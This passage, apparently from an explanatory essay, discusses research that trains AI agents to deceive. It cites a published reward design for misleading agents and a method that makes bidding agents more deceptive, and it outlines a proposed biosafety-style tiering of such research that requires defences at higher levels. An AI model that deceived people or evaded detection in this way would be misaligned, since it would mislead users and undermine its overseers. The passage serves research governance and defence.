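Finally, this research could help people build deceptive agents. Aitchison and colleagues designed a reward that trains an agent to mislead, and they published the code. Starace and colleagues argue that banning such work wouldn't help, because capable models develop the ability to deceive anyway, and nobody can develop defences without studying it. Similarly, the European Union's AI Act bans harmful deceptive systems from the market but exempts research carried out before they reach it.

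One proposal sets four levels of precaution for research on deception, modelled on those for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. The level depends on what the research could enable, not on what the researchers intend. The research is scored on how severe and lasting the harm could be, how many people it could affect and how vulnerable they are, and the worst score sets the level. Brief deception that the researchers reveal at once needs only ordinary documentation, while a system built to evade detection needs an outside security audit and notice to regulators.

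For studies at level three or above, researchers must develop a way to detect or limit any deceptive ability they create. This seems the most useful of the rules, and it would change current practice. Ying and colleagues, for example, published a method that makes bidding agents more deceptive and left defences to later work. If their study counted as level three, they would have had to supply a defence too.
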